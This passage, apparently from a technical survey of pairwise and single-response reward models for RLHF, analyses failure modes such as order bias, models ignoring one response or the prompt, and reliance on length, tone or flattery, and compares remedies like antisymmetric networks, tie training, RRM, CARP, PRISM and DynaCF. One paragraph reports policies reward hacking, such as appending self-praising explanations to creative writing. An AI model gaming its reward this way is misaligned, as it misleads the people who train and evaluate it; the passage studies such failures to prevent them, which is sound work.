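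Xu and colleagues also tested different reference answers on a smaller model, which gives more direct evidence about the collapse. If the reward model had ignored the reference, changing it would only have shifted all the rewards for a given prompt by the same amount, and the policy should have come out the same. But as noted earlier, the policy scored 2.5 points higher with the best of thirty samples as the reference than with a single sample. This suggests that the reward model was using the reference, although there is only one result per setting and some of the difference is probably noise. Even the worst of five samples made a better reference than a single sample, by 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues think this is because the quality of single samples varies more from prompt to prompt.

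Xu and colleagues also trained a single-response model to reproduce the two-response model's output as a difference of scores, r(y) - r(b). They used those scores, instead of the comparison, as the target for a value network that didn't read the reference. The policy did worse on five of six skills, by 2.3 to 3.1 points. They attribute the drop to the loss of direct comparison, but the value network had also lost access to the reference, which could explain the drop just as well.

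The largest reported gain comes from Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a policy with a reward model that compares responses along several dimensions and can represent cyclic preferences. The policy won 56.5% of the time on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own and the score corrects for length. A policy trained using GRPO and a Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size, trained on the same data, won 41.9% of the time.

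Other results in the same paper suggest that most of the gain comes from keeping several kinds of quality apart, rather than from the cycles. When Umer and colleagues used the same kind of reward model with two older training methods, it did slightly worse than Bradley-Terry at the 8-billion-parameter size (39.5% against 42.6%, and 39.0% against 40.4%). Their own method normalises each dimension separately, so that none can dominate the reward, and shifts weight away from any dimension the policy starts to exploit. Removing the separate normalisation lowered the win rate by about 4 points, and removing the reweighting lowered it by 3.7. With only one dimension, the win rate was 44.2%. A developer could also keep the kinds of quality apart by using several single-response scores.

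Jia and colleagues report that the policy they trained on pairwise comparisons kept improving and resisted reward hacking better than one they trained on single scores. A typical hack in creative writing is to append a long explanation of how well the text meets the request. However, their pairwise judge also writes out principles and a critique before it scores, and the single-score baseline doesn't. That step could explain the difference, and many comparisons of reward-model accuracy have the same confound.

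Song and colleagues come closer to separating the two, because their single-response judge also writes a critique. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same prompts with different reward models and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Their judge raised accuracy from 47.9% to 54.0%, a larger gain than RRM-32B produced by comparing two responses. It used 8 evaluations per prompt, while RRM-32B needed 32 comparisons. When they used the saved computation to average four scores per response, accuracy rose to 56.6%, which also beat RM-R1, another two-response judge. A policy can evidently learn just as well from a reward model that reads one response at a time, but the judges had different training data, so this doesn't prove that comparison is useless.

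## Building the symmetry into the model or the data

The five-term loss discourages the collapse by training the model on self-comparisons. Developers can also shuffle the order of the responses within each training pair, subtract the model's output for one order from its output for the other, build the symmetry into the network, or add tied pairs to the data. To compare these methods, we have to distinguish the collapse from a second failure, separate scoring, where the model scores each response alone and compares them only by the difference r(a) - r(b).

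A model is antisymmetric if R(a, b) = -R(b, a), which makes every self-comparison R(a, a) zero. A model that ignores its second response can meet this condition only by scoring every response zero, so antisymmetry rules out the collapse. The model can still score the two responses separately, because r(a) - r(b) is also antisymmetric.

### Shuffling or doubling the training pairs

The method that takes the least computation is to put the chosen response in a random position. Xu and colleagues instead train on every pair in both orders. Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, point out that doubling the data this way encourages antisymmetry without guaranteeing it on new inputs, and that it increases the computation needed for training. Xu and colleagues' own model still had a four-point gap in accuracy between the two orders on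 unfamiliar prompts.

Zhang and colleagues call the output of models trained on shuffled pairs "highly asymmetric" but don't measure the asymmetry. Kirin (2026) measures it in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, using a small evaluator trained on the hidden states of a frozen language model, with the two replies swapped at random. After two passes through the data, the evaluator picked the preferred reply in 94.9% of test pairs when that reply came first and in 19.2% when it came second. In 75.8% of pairs, it chose whichever reply came first. The symmetric part of its score was on average 1.5 times as large as the antisymmetric part, which on its own was right 64.7% of the time. The first version of the paper reported 95.2% accuracy because Kirin had always put the preferred reply first in testing.

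Shuffling eventually removed most of this bias. The average symmetric part was 1.26 after the second pass, 0.83 after the third and -0.04 after the fourth. The accuracy of the antisymmetric part hardly changed over these passes, so the amount of order bias in the finished model depended mainly on when training stopped.

This order bias is a different problem from the collapse. Kirin's evaluator subtracts one reply's summary from the other's and passes only the difference to the rest of the network, so every reply gets the same score against itself and the model can't ignore only one of the two. It had mostly learned a constant preference for the first position. The correlation between its scores in the two orders was -0.93, and a purely constant bias would give exactly -1. A collapsed model would output f(a) in one order and f(b) in the other, and there is little reason for one to fall as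 the other rises. Kirin had taken the strong negative correlation as a sign that the evaluator was sound. The correlation is decent evidence against a collapse, but it can't reveal a constant bias, which shows up only in the average score.

With the one-call loss, shuffling works better against a constant bias than against the collapse, because a constant bias raises the loss on every pair, while the collapse may not raise it at all.

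Order bias is also large in some published judges. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that on one instruction-following test, the accuracy of RRM-7B, a judge that reasons before its verdict, was 75.8% with one order of the responses and 29.6% with another. These average 52.7%, barely better than guessing. The paper's own judge gave stable results in every order, so a bias this large is avoidable. *AesRM* (2026) found that UniRM, a reward model for images and video, chose the same position in both orders for 29.9% of pairs on one video benchmark and 10.4% on another.

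### Subtracting one order from the other

A developer who doesn't want to rely on training can run the model in both orders and use

R(a, b) - R(b, a) = 2A(a, b).

Subtracting the score for the swapped order, R(a, b) - R(b, a), cancels the symmetric part of R, whether that part is constant or depends on the responses. Every self-comparison becomes R(a, a) - R(a, a), which is exactly zero. A collapsed model that scores only the first response, R(a, b) = f(a), becomes f(a) - f(b), which depends on both responses.

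Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, train and test their models on this difference. They use the two-call loss, so R alone could have collapsed, but the difference would still have ranked responses correctly. They add that a developer can score one response during policy training by leaving the second response empty. The second response is then the same every time, so a collapsed model and one that compares both responses would favor the same policy, provided the model can handle an empty response, which it never saw in training.

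PIT could have used the difference as its reward instead of adding self-comparison terms to its loss. The two options differ partly in when they need extra computation. PIT's loss needs four calls for each training pair and one for each response it scores afterwards, while subtraction needs two for each training pair and two for each response. With N training pairs and M responses to score, the totals are 4N + M and 2N + 2M. PIT's loss therefore needs fewer calls when M is greater than 2N, and policy training often scores far more than 2N responses.

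The best evidence that the second call is worth its cost comes from image generation. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, trained an image generator with rewards from a general-purpose model that compares two images at a time. Each group of eight images has 28 pairs, so using both orders takes 56 calls. They tried three ways of turning the answers into rewards and counted how often an automatic preference score rated the trained generator's image above the original generator's:

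| Reward | Calls per group | Win rate over the original generator |
|---|---|---|
| One order | 28 | 62.6% |
| Both orders, one vote each | 56 | 63.2% |
| Both orders, summed log-odds | 56 | 66.4% |

Over 24 training runs per method, summing the log-odds from both orders beat using one order by 3.4 points (95% interval 0.5 to 6.4). It also stayed ahead when the one-order method trained for longer, so that both used the same computing time.

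In the one-order version, the first image won 62.5% of comparisons. The image with the lower number always came first, so this bias alone made the average reward fall from 0.625 for the first image in a group to 0.376 for the last. Randomising the order would have removed this trend, but each comparison would still have been biased. For example, after its second pass through the data, Kirin's evaluator would have been right 57.1% of the time with each pair in a random order, compared with 64.7% with both orders combined.

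Calling the judge a second time with the images swapped helped little when Chang and colleagues only counted votes, because a vote discards how strongly the judge prefers an image. Suppose the judge favors image x by 3 when x comes first and image y by 1 when y comes first. The votes are tied, but subtracting the margins leaves x ahead by 2. On one set of images, the judge's choice changed with the order for 45% of pairs, and voting treats all of those as ties.

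The guarantee of a zero score applies only to exact copies. Kumar and colleagues compared responses with copies that had a short opening added. One model, trained on legal advice from Reddit, preferred the copy that began "I am a woman." to the original in 98.8% of cases. Adding the same sentence to only the worse response in each pair lowered the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points. Subtracting the scores for the two orders can't correct this, because the preference is in the antisymmetric part of the score, which subtraction keeps.

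Subtraction doesn't prevent separate scoring either. If the underlying model has collapsed, the developer gets only what a single-response model would give, with many more calls. When the model does compare the responses, the difference can express preferences that single scores can't, such as cycles. Chang and colleagues show a group of images in which their summed scores form one.

### Networks that are antisymmetric by construction

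Neural networks that compare items are older than reward models. *SortNet* (2023) describes a sorting algorithm that uses a trained network to decide which of two objects should come first. DirectRanker, the network in *Pairwise Learning to Rank by Neural Networks Revisited*, is antisymmetric because it passes the difference between two documents' scores to an output neuron with an antisymmetric activation function and no bias term. Kirin's evaluator also starts from a difference, but its later layers don't meet these conditions, so it could favor the first position. DirectRanker can't collapse, but it has to score each document separately.

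Zhang and colleagues' General Preference Model (GPM) keeps the antisymmetry without this limit. It gives each response a vector instead of a score. In the smallest version, response a has two numbers, a1 and a2, and

R(a, b) = a1 b2 - a2 b1.

A model can give each response two numbers and score response a against response b as a1 b2 - a2 b1. Swapping the responses changes the sign of the score, and the score of a response against itself is a1 a2 - a2 a1, or zero. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula becomes a1 - b1, so the Bradley-Terry model is a special case.

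Take rock, paper and scissors. Place the three at equal distances around a circle, with rock at (1, 0), scissors at (-0.5, 0.866) and paper at (-0.5, -0.866). Then:

- Rock against scissors is 1 × 0.866 - 0 × (-0.5) = 0.866.
- Scissors against paper is (-0.5) × (-0.866) - 0.866 × (-0.5) = 0.866.
- Paper against rock is (-0.5) × 0 - (-0.866) × 1 = 0.866.

All three scores are positive, as the cycle requires. Zhang and colleagues divide the score by 0.1 before applying the sigmoid in their experiments, so a score of 0.866 corresponds to a win probability of 99.98%, compared with 50% for the best Bradley-Terry model.

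The full model uses several such pairs of numbers and adds up their scores, with weights that depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that enough pairs can reproduce any antisymmetric table of scores. The network processes each response alone, so K responses need only K calls. This takes much less compute than processing responses two at a time, but the network can't compare two responses while processing them.

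On Zhang and colleagues' four small datasets of cycles, GPM was 100% accurate, while the Bradley-Terry model scored 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. Zhang and colleagues compare the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing, but a model that gives each response a single score can always get two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so three of those results are close to the ceiling of 66.7%. The cycles are also somewhat artificial, because each comparison in a cycle uses ratings on a different criterion. For example, response a might beat b on honesty while b beats c on helpfulness.

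The results on RewardBench are more relevant to ordinary use:

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | GPM, two numbers per response | GPM, best size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 74.85 | 80.33 | 82.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.56 | 91.37 | 91.90 |

Most of the gain disappears with the larger base model. Cyclic preferences are also unlikely to explain the gain, because RewardBench typically compares one good response with one bad response per prompt, and a single score per response can order any collection of separate pairs correctly. GPM may instead be easier to train, especially when the base model is small.

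### Whether real preferences need more than separate scores

Kirin tested whether reading both replies together helps, using two small networks trained on the same 32,000 pairs of replies. One scores each reply and subtracts, f(a) - f(b). The other reads both replies together and computes (g(a, b) - g(b, a))/2. Both are antisymmetric, so neither can learn to ignore one reply. They differ only in that the second can compare the replies in ways that separate scores cannot capture. The first picked the preferred reply in 64.9% of 8,000 held-out pairs and the second in 65.6%. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.0 to 1.4 points, which Kirin counts as unresolved under a rule fixed in advance. In two further comparisons, reading both replies together made a difference of -0.3 and 0.0 points. However, the networks received only averages of the hidden states, and averaging may remove details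 that a close comparison needs.

Other data do seem to break the assumption that every item has a single score. Chau and colleagues compared two versions of a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from similar examples. One version makes this assumption, while the other can approximate any continuous antisymmetric function of two items. The more general version did better on all of their real-world datasets, none of which involved language-model responses.

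Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, tested whether people's votes on a public chatbot leaderboard could be explained by giving each chatbot a single score. The fit was good for small groups of chatbots, where only about 10% of random splits of the data exceeded the test's threshold, but with 21 chatbots about 60% did. However, Makur and Singh kept track of which chatbot's answer came first, so if voters preferred one position, that would count as a misfit even without any cycles. Their result also concerns chatbots compared across many prompts, whereas a reward model compares responses to the same prompt, and those comparisons might fit single scores better or worse.

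Most preference datasets put each response in only one pair, so they contain no cycles for a richer network to learn from. To train a network that does more than score each response separately, developers would need to collect comparisons among three or more responses to each prompt.

### Training on ties

The remaining method leaves the network alone and adds pairs that should come out even. Identical pairs are the simplest kind, because a developer can make them without asking an annotator. In the one-call form, the developer labels each one by a coin flip, which gives an average loss of

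(sp(-R(a, a)) + sp(R(a, a)))/2.

This is lowest when R(a, a) is zero, so identical pairs also fix the constant c that the five-term loss leaves free.

Identical pairs also penalize a model for ignoring one response, which the one-call loss does not do when each response appears in only one pair. Suppose a developer trains on every preference pair in both orders and adds one identical pair per response. Each chosen response then appears first in two comparisons, winning one and tying the other. A collapsed model, which reads only the first response, does best by predicting a 75% chance of winning in both, for a total loss of 1.125 per response. A model that reads both responses can get down to 0.693, the unavoidable loss on the tie. Without the identical pairs, both models could reach zero.

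A loss based on the difference between the two orders gets no training signal from identical pairs, because the difference is zero whatever the model outputs. Some datasets contain such pairs by accident. Kirin found 34 among 8,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. When the software cut off the end of long conversations, where the replies differ, the number rose to 649.

Scientists who predict differences between molecules use self-comparison as a test. *DeepDelta* describes a network that takes two molecules and predicts how much a property, such as absorption, changes from one to the other. The predicted change should be zero when a molecule is paired with itself, and the average error on these pairs was 0.127. The paper also checks that swapping the molecules reverses the sign and that differences add up across three molecules. This network is much less likely than a preference model to learn to ignore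 one input, because its labels are numbers and it would miss all the variation that the ignored molecule contributes to the difference. A preference model that passes the addition test perfectly is scoring each response separately.

Like PIT's self-comparison terms, training on identical pairs doesn't stop a model from learning to output zero when the two responses match and to ignore one of them otherwise. Ties between different responses prevent this, provided that they include both good and bad responses, because a collapsed model would have to output zero for responses that it scores high or low elsewhere.

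Statisticians worked out how to model such ties long ago. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) traces the idea to Glenn and David in 1960, who added a threshold below which a judge can't tell two items apart. Rao and Kupper did the same for the Bradley-Terry model in 1967. Davidson's version, from 1970, can be written as

P(tie) = v / (e^(d/2) + e^(-d/2) + v),

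where d is the gap between the scores and v sets how common ties are. With v = 1, the chance of a tie is 33% when the scores are equal, 24% when they differ by 2 and 12% when they differ by 4. In a two-response model that makes one call per pair, R(a, b) takes the place of d, so every tie pulls R(a, b) towards zero.

According to the same paper, these models assume that ties are a minority of outcomes and occur between nearly equal items. Adding a copy of every response would break that assumption, and a fitted v would overstate how often annotators see a tie. Genuine ties are harder to get, and *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* leaves human-labelled datasets with ties to future work. Liu and colleagues instead use tie labels to make a reward model take the prompt into account.

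*Pairwise Learning to Rank by Neural Networks Revisited* argues against training on ties because documents of equal relevance have no correct order, so forcing their scores to match restricts the network without improving the ranking. That is reasonable for a search engine, but a reward model's scores also train a policy, and unequal scores for equally good responses push the policy towards differences that don't matter. A model that scores each response separately can still represent a tie, because r(a) - r(b) is zero whenever the two scores are equal.

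The table compares the methods, with the five-term loss for reference:

| Method | Score of a response against itself | Does the collapse survive? | Can the model go beyond separate scores? | Calls to score one pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random or doubled order, one-call loss | Often near 0, no guarantee | Yes, if each response appears in one pair | Yes | 1 |
| Subtracting the two orders | Exactly 0 | No, it becomes f(a) - f(b) | Yes | 2 |
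| DirectRanker | Exactly 0 | No | No | 1 per response |
| General Preference Model | Exactly 0 | No | Yes, through vectors | 1 per response |
| Identical pairs as ties, one-call loss | Close to 0 | Only as a copy detector | Yes | 1 |
| Ties between different responses, one-call loss | Close to 0 | Unlikely, if good and bad responses both tie | Yes | 1 |
| Five-term loss | Close to a constant | Only as a copy detector | Yes | 1 |

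## Reward models that ignore the prompt and rely on surface features

The remedies so far change the responses or their order, but not the prompt. A reward model could therefore pass every test for the collapse and still compare two responses without using the prompt. Single-response reward models can also ignore the prompt, and most of the evidence comes from them.

### Why the prompt is easy to ignore

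With the prompt written back in, a single-response reward model gives the score r(x, y), and the Bradley-Terry loss on a preference pair is

sp(-(r(x, w) - r(x, l))).

Both responses are scored with the same prompt, and the loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. A reward model can widen this gap using only the text of the responses, for instance by rewarding length or a polite opening. Mao, Xu and colleagues explain in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) that a model can fit the training set from the responses alone because most responses appear in only one pair.

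Ignoring the prompt can raise the loss, unlike the collapse, which does not raise the two-call loss if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose a dataset compares the answers "Paris" and "Rome" twice, once for the capital of France and once for the capital of Italy. A model that ignores the prompt must give each answer the same score both times, so the best it can do is score the two answers equally, for a loss of 0.693 on each pair. A model that reads the prompt can bring both losses close to zero. The loss therefore penalises ignoring the prompt if the data contain pairs like these, but ordinary preference data rarely do.

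The one-call loss is a closer parallel, because it penalises the collapse only if the same response wins some comparisons and loses others. Self-comparison terms that change only the second response can't help here because the prompt is the same in all of their scores. Useful comparisons would keep the responses the same and change the prompt.

### Tests that delete or replace the prompt

The simplest partial-input test removes some of the prompt and measures how far accuracy falls. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HH-RLHF, where the prompt is a whole conversation, and masked the conversation from the beginning. Accuracy on held-out pairs fell slowly at first:

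| Share of the conversation masked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.88% |
| 90% | 68.48% |
| 97% | 61.84% |

With only the last 3% of the conversation unmasked, the model kept more than half of its advantage over guessing. Dou and colleagues conclude that it often judges mainly by the response. However, they masked the conversation from the beginning, so the user's latest message was masked last, and they also found that the text that matters for judging a response tends to come near the end. Masking the first 90% lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, and masking the next 7% lowered it by another 6.6, so the model does use the end of the conversation.

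The proposed remedy, AttnRM, uses a language model to mark the parts of the conversation that matter. Extra loss terms increase the reward model's attention to those parts and spread it evenly over their words. On helpfulness prompts, a policy trained with this reward model won 38% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 22%. On summaries, it won 62% and lost 29%. These win rates are better evidence for AttnRM than the attention weights are, because a network can attend to a word without the word affecting the score.

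Testing a reward model by deleting the whole prompt can understate how much the model relies on it. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that grade step-by-step solutions to maths problems and were trained on labels of correct and incorrect work rather than preference pairs. Deleting the problem changed the models' scores less than any other edit they tested. When one of the models picked the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 66.5% with the problem and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% without a reward model.

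Replacing the numbers in the problem with random ones changed the scores much more than deleting the problem did, and so did pairing solutions with the wrong problems. A model that ignored the problem would have given each solution the same score every time. A worked solution usually repeats the numbers it needs, so a model can often score it without seeing the problem and still detect a mismatch when the problem is there. Replacing the prompt is therefore a better test of whether a model uses it, because deletion only tests whether the model needs it.

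Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, by taking preference pairs from two of its training datasets and replacing their prompts with prompts from other examples. The score gaps between chosen and rejected responses stayed centred near their original values, although a good judge would have little reason to prefer either response when both answer a different question. Because the model had trained on these pairs, it may have memorised which responses were chosen, and the gaps could behave differently on new pairs.

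In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had good responses rewritten in two longer versions, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted from the question. A 9-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model preferred the on-topic version in 50.0% of the helpfulness examples, no better than guessing. The examples came from only about 100 preference pairs, so the true rate could be about ten points higher or lower, but even 60% would be poor.

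None of the reward models in these tests had more than 9 billion parameters. Much larger reward models, such as the one NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Nano, may rely more on the prompt.

### Splitting the reward into two parts

Mao and colleagues also tried to measure how much of a reward gap comes from the prompt. They write the score as

r(x, y) = r1(x, y) + r2(y),

where r2, the prompt-free reward, depends only on the response, and r1, the prompt-related reward, is the rest. For each pair of responses, they look for the prompt-free gap d that satisfies

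average over prompts x' of sigmoid(r(x', w) - r(x', l) - d) = 1/2.

Subtracting d leaves the model with no preference for either response on average across prompts. The left side falls steadily as d rises, so a binary search finds d without training another model.

For example, suppose the chosen response leads by 3 under its own prompt and by 1 under another prompt, and the two prompts have equal weight. Then d is 2, because sigmoid(1) and sigmoid(-1) average to one half. Two points of the lead are prompt-free, and one comes from the prompt. If the model ignored the prompt, the response would lead by 3 under both prompts, and the whole lead would be prompt-free.

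Averaging the scores themselves would be simpler, but a few extreme values could dominate the average. In an example from the paper, one response leads by a million on 0.1% of prompts and trails by 1 on all the others. Its average lead is about 1,000, even though it scores lower on nearly every prompt. The formula above gives a prompt-free gap of about -1, which matches the result on most prompts.

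The prompt-free share of the reward gap also depends on how much weight each prompt gets. Ideally, a prompt's weight would reflect how likely it is to produce both responses. When this is unknown, Mao and colleagues give the true prompt a fixed weight, chosen by the developer, and divide the rest equally among random prompts. If the true prompt got all the weight, the entire gap would count as prompt-free, even for a model that uses prompts perfectly.

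Mao and colleagues use the split to decide which pairs to train on. At each step, they update the model on pairs with small or negative prompt-free gaps and put the others back for later. Updating on a pair with a large prompt-free gap may only strengthen a preference that has nothing to do with the prompt, while updating on a pair with a negative gap helps to correct such a preference.

The method was tested on two artificial datasets with a 1-billion-parameter model. In the first, the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs, and the method raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 50.6% to 55.8%.

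The second dataset resembles the example with Paris and Rome. Mao and colleagues copied preference pairs, added a request to the prompt for the shortest or longest possible response, and reversed the label, so the same two responses had opposite labels under different prompts. Ordinary training on the mixture gave 46.4% accuracy, compared with 52.0% for training on the original pairs alone, and the model's prompt-free reward strongly favored the responses that annotators had originally rejected. Their method reached 51.6%. All of these accuracies are close to guessing, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a small model may ignore the prompt even when the data penalize it for doing so.

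On 300,000 ordinary preference pairs, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with their method scored 82% on RewardBench, against 72% with ordinary training. The ten-point gain probably overstates the benefit, because the baseline is weak. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists a Bradley-Terry model built on Llama 3 8B whose four category scores average about 85%.

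### How RRM borrows responses from other prompts

Liu and colleagues designed RRM in 2024 to supply the comparisons that ordinary data lack. They start from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The prompt and the two responses determine a contextual signal S, which captures how much better one response answers the prompt. The responses alone determine an artifact A, which covers everything unrelated to the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening. S causes the preference label C, but it is unclear whether A does too. Ordinary data can't always settle this, because if the better response is always longer, quality and length explain the labels equally well.

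To separate the two, Liu and colleagues shuffle the dataset twice, so that each prompt also gets the responses to two other prompts. It then has six responses, two of its own and four borrowed, which form 15 pairs:

| Responses in the pair | Pairs per prompt | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Both on topic | 1 | The annotator's choice |
| One on topic, one borrowed | 8 | The on-topic response wins |
| Both borrowed | 6 | Tie |

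Even the rejected response is labeled as better than every response borrowed from another prompt, because Liu and colleagues assume that it is still an acceptable answer to its own prompt. Ties get a target probability of 0.5 in their two-response model.

Many of the 14 new pairs per prompt are too easy to teach the model much. Liu and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary model first, ran it on a random half of the new pairs, and kept those where its probability was off by at least 0.2. They kept about a third of the new pairs it was run on, which, with the 700,000 original pairs, made 2.4 million training examples. Many of the pairs they kept were probably ties between two irrelevant responses, where the ordinary model had confidently preferred one.

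RRM raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.61% to 84.15% for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Lu and colleagues later re-ran the method with a model of the same size, using 70,000 preference pairs. Their model scores one response at a time, so they handled ties with a squared penalty on the gap between the two scores. The table gives the results as simple averages of the four categories:

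| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, ordinary | 97.77 | 51.54 | 78.54 | 94.58 | 80.61 |
| Liu and colleagues, RRM | 96.51 | 65.57 | 83.90 | 90.62 | 84.15 |
| Lu and colleagues, ordinary | 96.37 | 63.37 | 89.73 | 82.88 | 83.09 |
| Lu and colleagues, RRM | 97.21 | 67.98 | 80.95 | 91.40 | 84.38 |

The gain shrank from 3.5 points to 1.3, and with a 2-billion-parameter model it disappeared. Safety and Reasoning also moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, and only the gain on Chat Hard appeared in both. Safety may have dropped because RRM labels a refusal borrowed from another prompt as the loser whenever the other response is on topic, even though a refusal such as "I can't help with that" suits almost any harmful request.

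The effect on policies was larger. Liu and colleagues trained policies with DPO on preferences from each reward model and compared them with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0. The length-controlled win rate was 33.46% with the ordinary reward model and 52.49% with RRM. ODIN, an earlier method that separates only length from quality, reached 48.29%, so removing the preference for length could account for most of the gain. RRM reached 51.73% without the ties, so they added little.

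### Whether RRM removes every context-free cue

Liu and colleagues also claim, as a formal proposition, that training on the original and borrowed pairs leaves no causal arrow from A to C. This is true of the borrowed pairs alone. Each response appears both on and off topic, so long responses win the mixed pairs no more often than short ones, and ties favor neither. But the original pairs can still teach a preference for length. Suppose the longer response wins 80% of them. A model that could see only length would learn from those pairs to give the longer response an 80% chance of winning. With 14 borrowed pairs added for each original one, that chance would fall to (0.8 + 14 × 0.5)/15, or 52%.

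The original pairs keep their labels, though, and a model that can recognise the topic could learn a different rule:

- If only one response is on topic, choose it.
- If neither is on topic, call a tie.
- If both are on topic, choose the longer one.

This rule fits every borrowed pair and is still right on 80% of the original pairs. In practice, both responses are normally on topic, so the rule is as biased towards length as before. The proposition is therefore false in general. Its proof is that an arrow from A to C would contradict the borrowed pairs, but this leaves out the original ones. The rule uses the prompt only to check the topic, much as a copy detector uses the second response only to check for a copy.

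In practice, RRM weakens such cues. Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses and trained an ordinary model and an RRM model on this data. Each model then picked the best of 8 or 64 new responses, some of which had the same opening. The RRM model was less likely to pick responses with that opening. In a separate test without the planted opening, the responses that RRM picked from 64 candidates averaged 1,770 characters, against 2,992 for the ordinary model.

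Liu and colleagues leave it to future work to pair responses that share the same artifacts. For example, if both on-topic responses were equally long, length could not explain the annotator's choice.

### Predicting the prompt from the response

Lu and colleagues leave the preference pairs as they are and add a measure of relevance to the loss. Their method, CARP, trains a small decoder to predict a numerical summary of the prompt from the response. The prediction error, s(y), should be low when the response addresses the prompt and higher when it contains padding or drifts away. The loss becomes

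sp(-(r(w) - r(l) + k(s(w) - s(l)))).

The errors, s(y), are set before the reward model trains. At the optimum, r(y) + k s(y) equals the ordinary Bradley-Terry score, so the reward r(y) that the model learns is that score minus k times the error.

By itself, the error barely predicts which response people prefer. On 300 preference pairs, the chosen response had the lower error only 48.7% of the time. But when the chosen response was compared with a longer or more flattering rewrite of itself, the original had the lower error 87.7% of the time. The error therefore seems to detect padding and flattery rather than overall quality.

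CARP raised the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench pairs from 83.22% to 86.83%. The unweighted average across categories, which is comparable with the table above, rose from 83.09% to 85.42%. On the rewrites that drifted off topic, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 64.2%, so the model still scored the off-topic version higher more than a third of the time.

CARP can work against safety, because a refusal of a harmful request looks off topic. Lu and colleagues therefore switch the extra term off when s(w) - s(l) is above 0.005, but safety accuracy still fell slightly, from 89.73% to 88.24%. For the larger model, k is 64,000, so just below the threshold the term adds about 320 to the gap. A pair there has practically no effect on training while the term is active, whereas a pair just above the threshold counts in full. Some of CARP's gain may therefore come from filtering the data.

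### Length, tone and formatting

A model that reads the prompt can still give length, tone or formatting too much weight. Ye and colleagues address several of these cues at once with a method called PRISM. It measures each response's length and variety of vocabulary and uses GPT-4o to rate qualities such as sycophancy, meaning how much the response flatters or agrees with the user. Its loss is

sp(-(r(w) - r(l) - λ1 K(w, l))) + λ2 C.

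K is close to 1 when the two responses have similar features and close to 0 when their features differ a lot. Pairs with similar features therefore need a slightly larger margin and have slightly more influence on training. C is the sum of the squared correlations between the reward and each feature in a batch of training examples.

The first change has little effect, because λ1 is never above 0.1. When the two scores are equal, it increases the gradient from 0.5 to at most 0.525. The correlation penalty probably matters more, but it needs a careful choice of features. Ye and colleagues include helpfulness in their list, and the formula as written would discourage the reward from tracking it.

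PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 87.0% for the best competing method in the paper. It averaged 71.0% on RM-Bench, compared with 70.1% for the next best model. Its scores on RM-Bench had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, whereas an ordinary model's scores correlated strongly with length.

However, RM-Bench also tests the effect of style more directly. The correct response has the more elaborate style in its Easy comparisons, and the wrong response does in its Hard comparisons. PRISM was right on 90.6% of the Easy comparisons and 46.9% of the Hard ones, so style still affected many of its choices.

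One possible reason is that the penalty pools responses to different prompts. The Bradley-Terry loss leaves a constant free in each prompt's scores, and these constants can then hide a preference for length. Suppose one prompt has responses of 100 and 200 words, with scores of 0 and 1, and another has responses of 300 and 400 words, with scores of -0.5 and 0.5. The longer response scores 1 higher both times, yet the correlation between length and score is zero. Computing the correlation within each prompt would expose the preference.

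Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, measure the sensitivity to style of each preference pair while the reward model trains. Before training, simple rules rewrite the chosen response to neutralise its formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases while keeping the content. A pair's sensitivity, s, is the average change in the reward gap when a rewrite replaces the original, plus a penalty for rewrites that reverse the preference. The pair's Bradley-Terry loss then gets the weight

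max(0.1, 1 - s).

If a rewrite reduces the gap from 1.5 to 0.9, s is 0.6 and the pair counts for 0.4. The results on RM-Bench, with PRISM for reference, are:

| Model | Easy | Hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Bradley-Terry | 91.3 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 50.0 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, Bradley-Terry | 90.3 | 49.8 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 54.4 | 36.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PRISM | 90.6 | 46.9 | 43.7 |

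DynaCF improves the Hard results with almost no loss on the Easy ones, but the smaller model only reaches chance on Hard. DynaCF and PRISM are only loosely comparable because they used different base models and training data.

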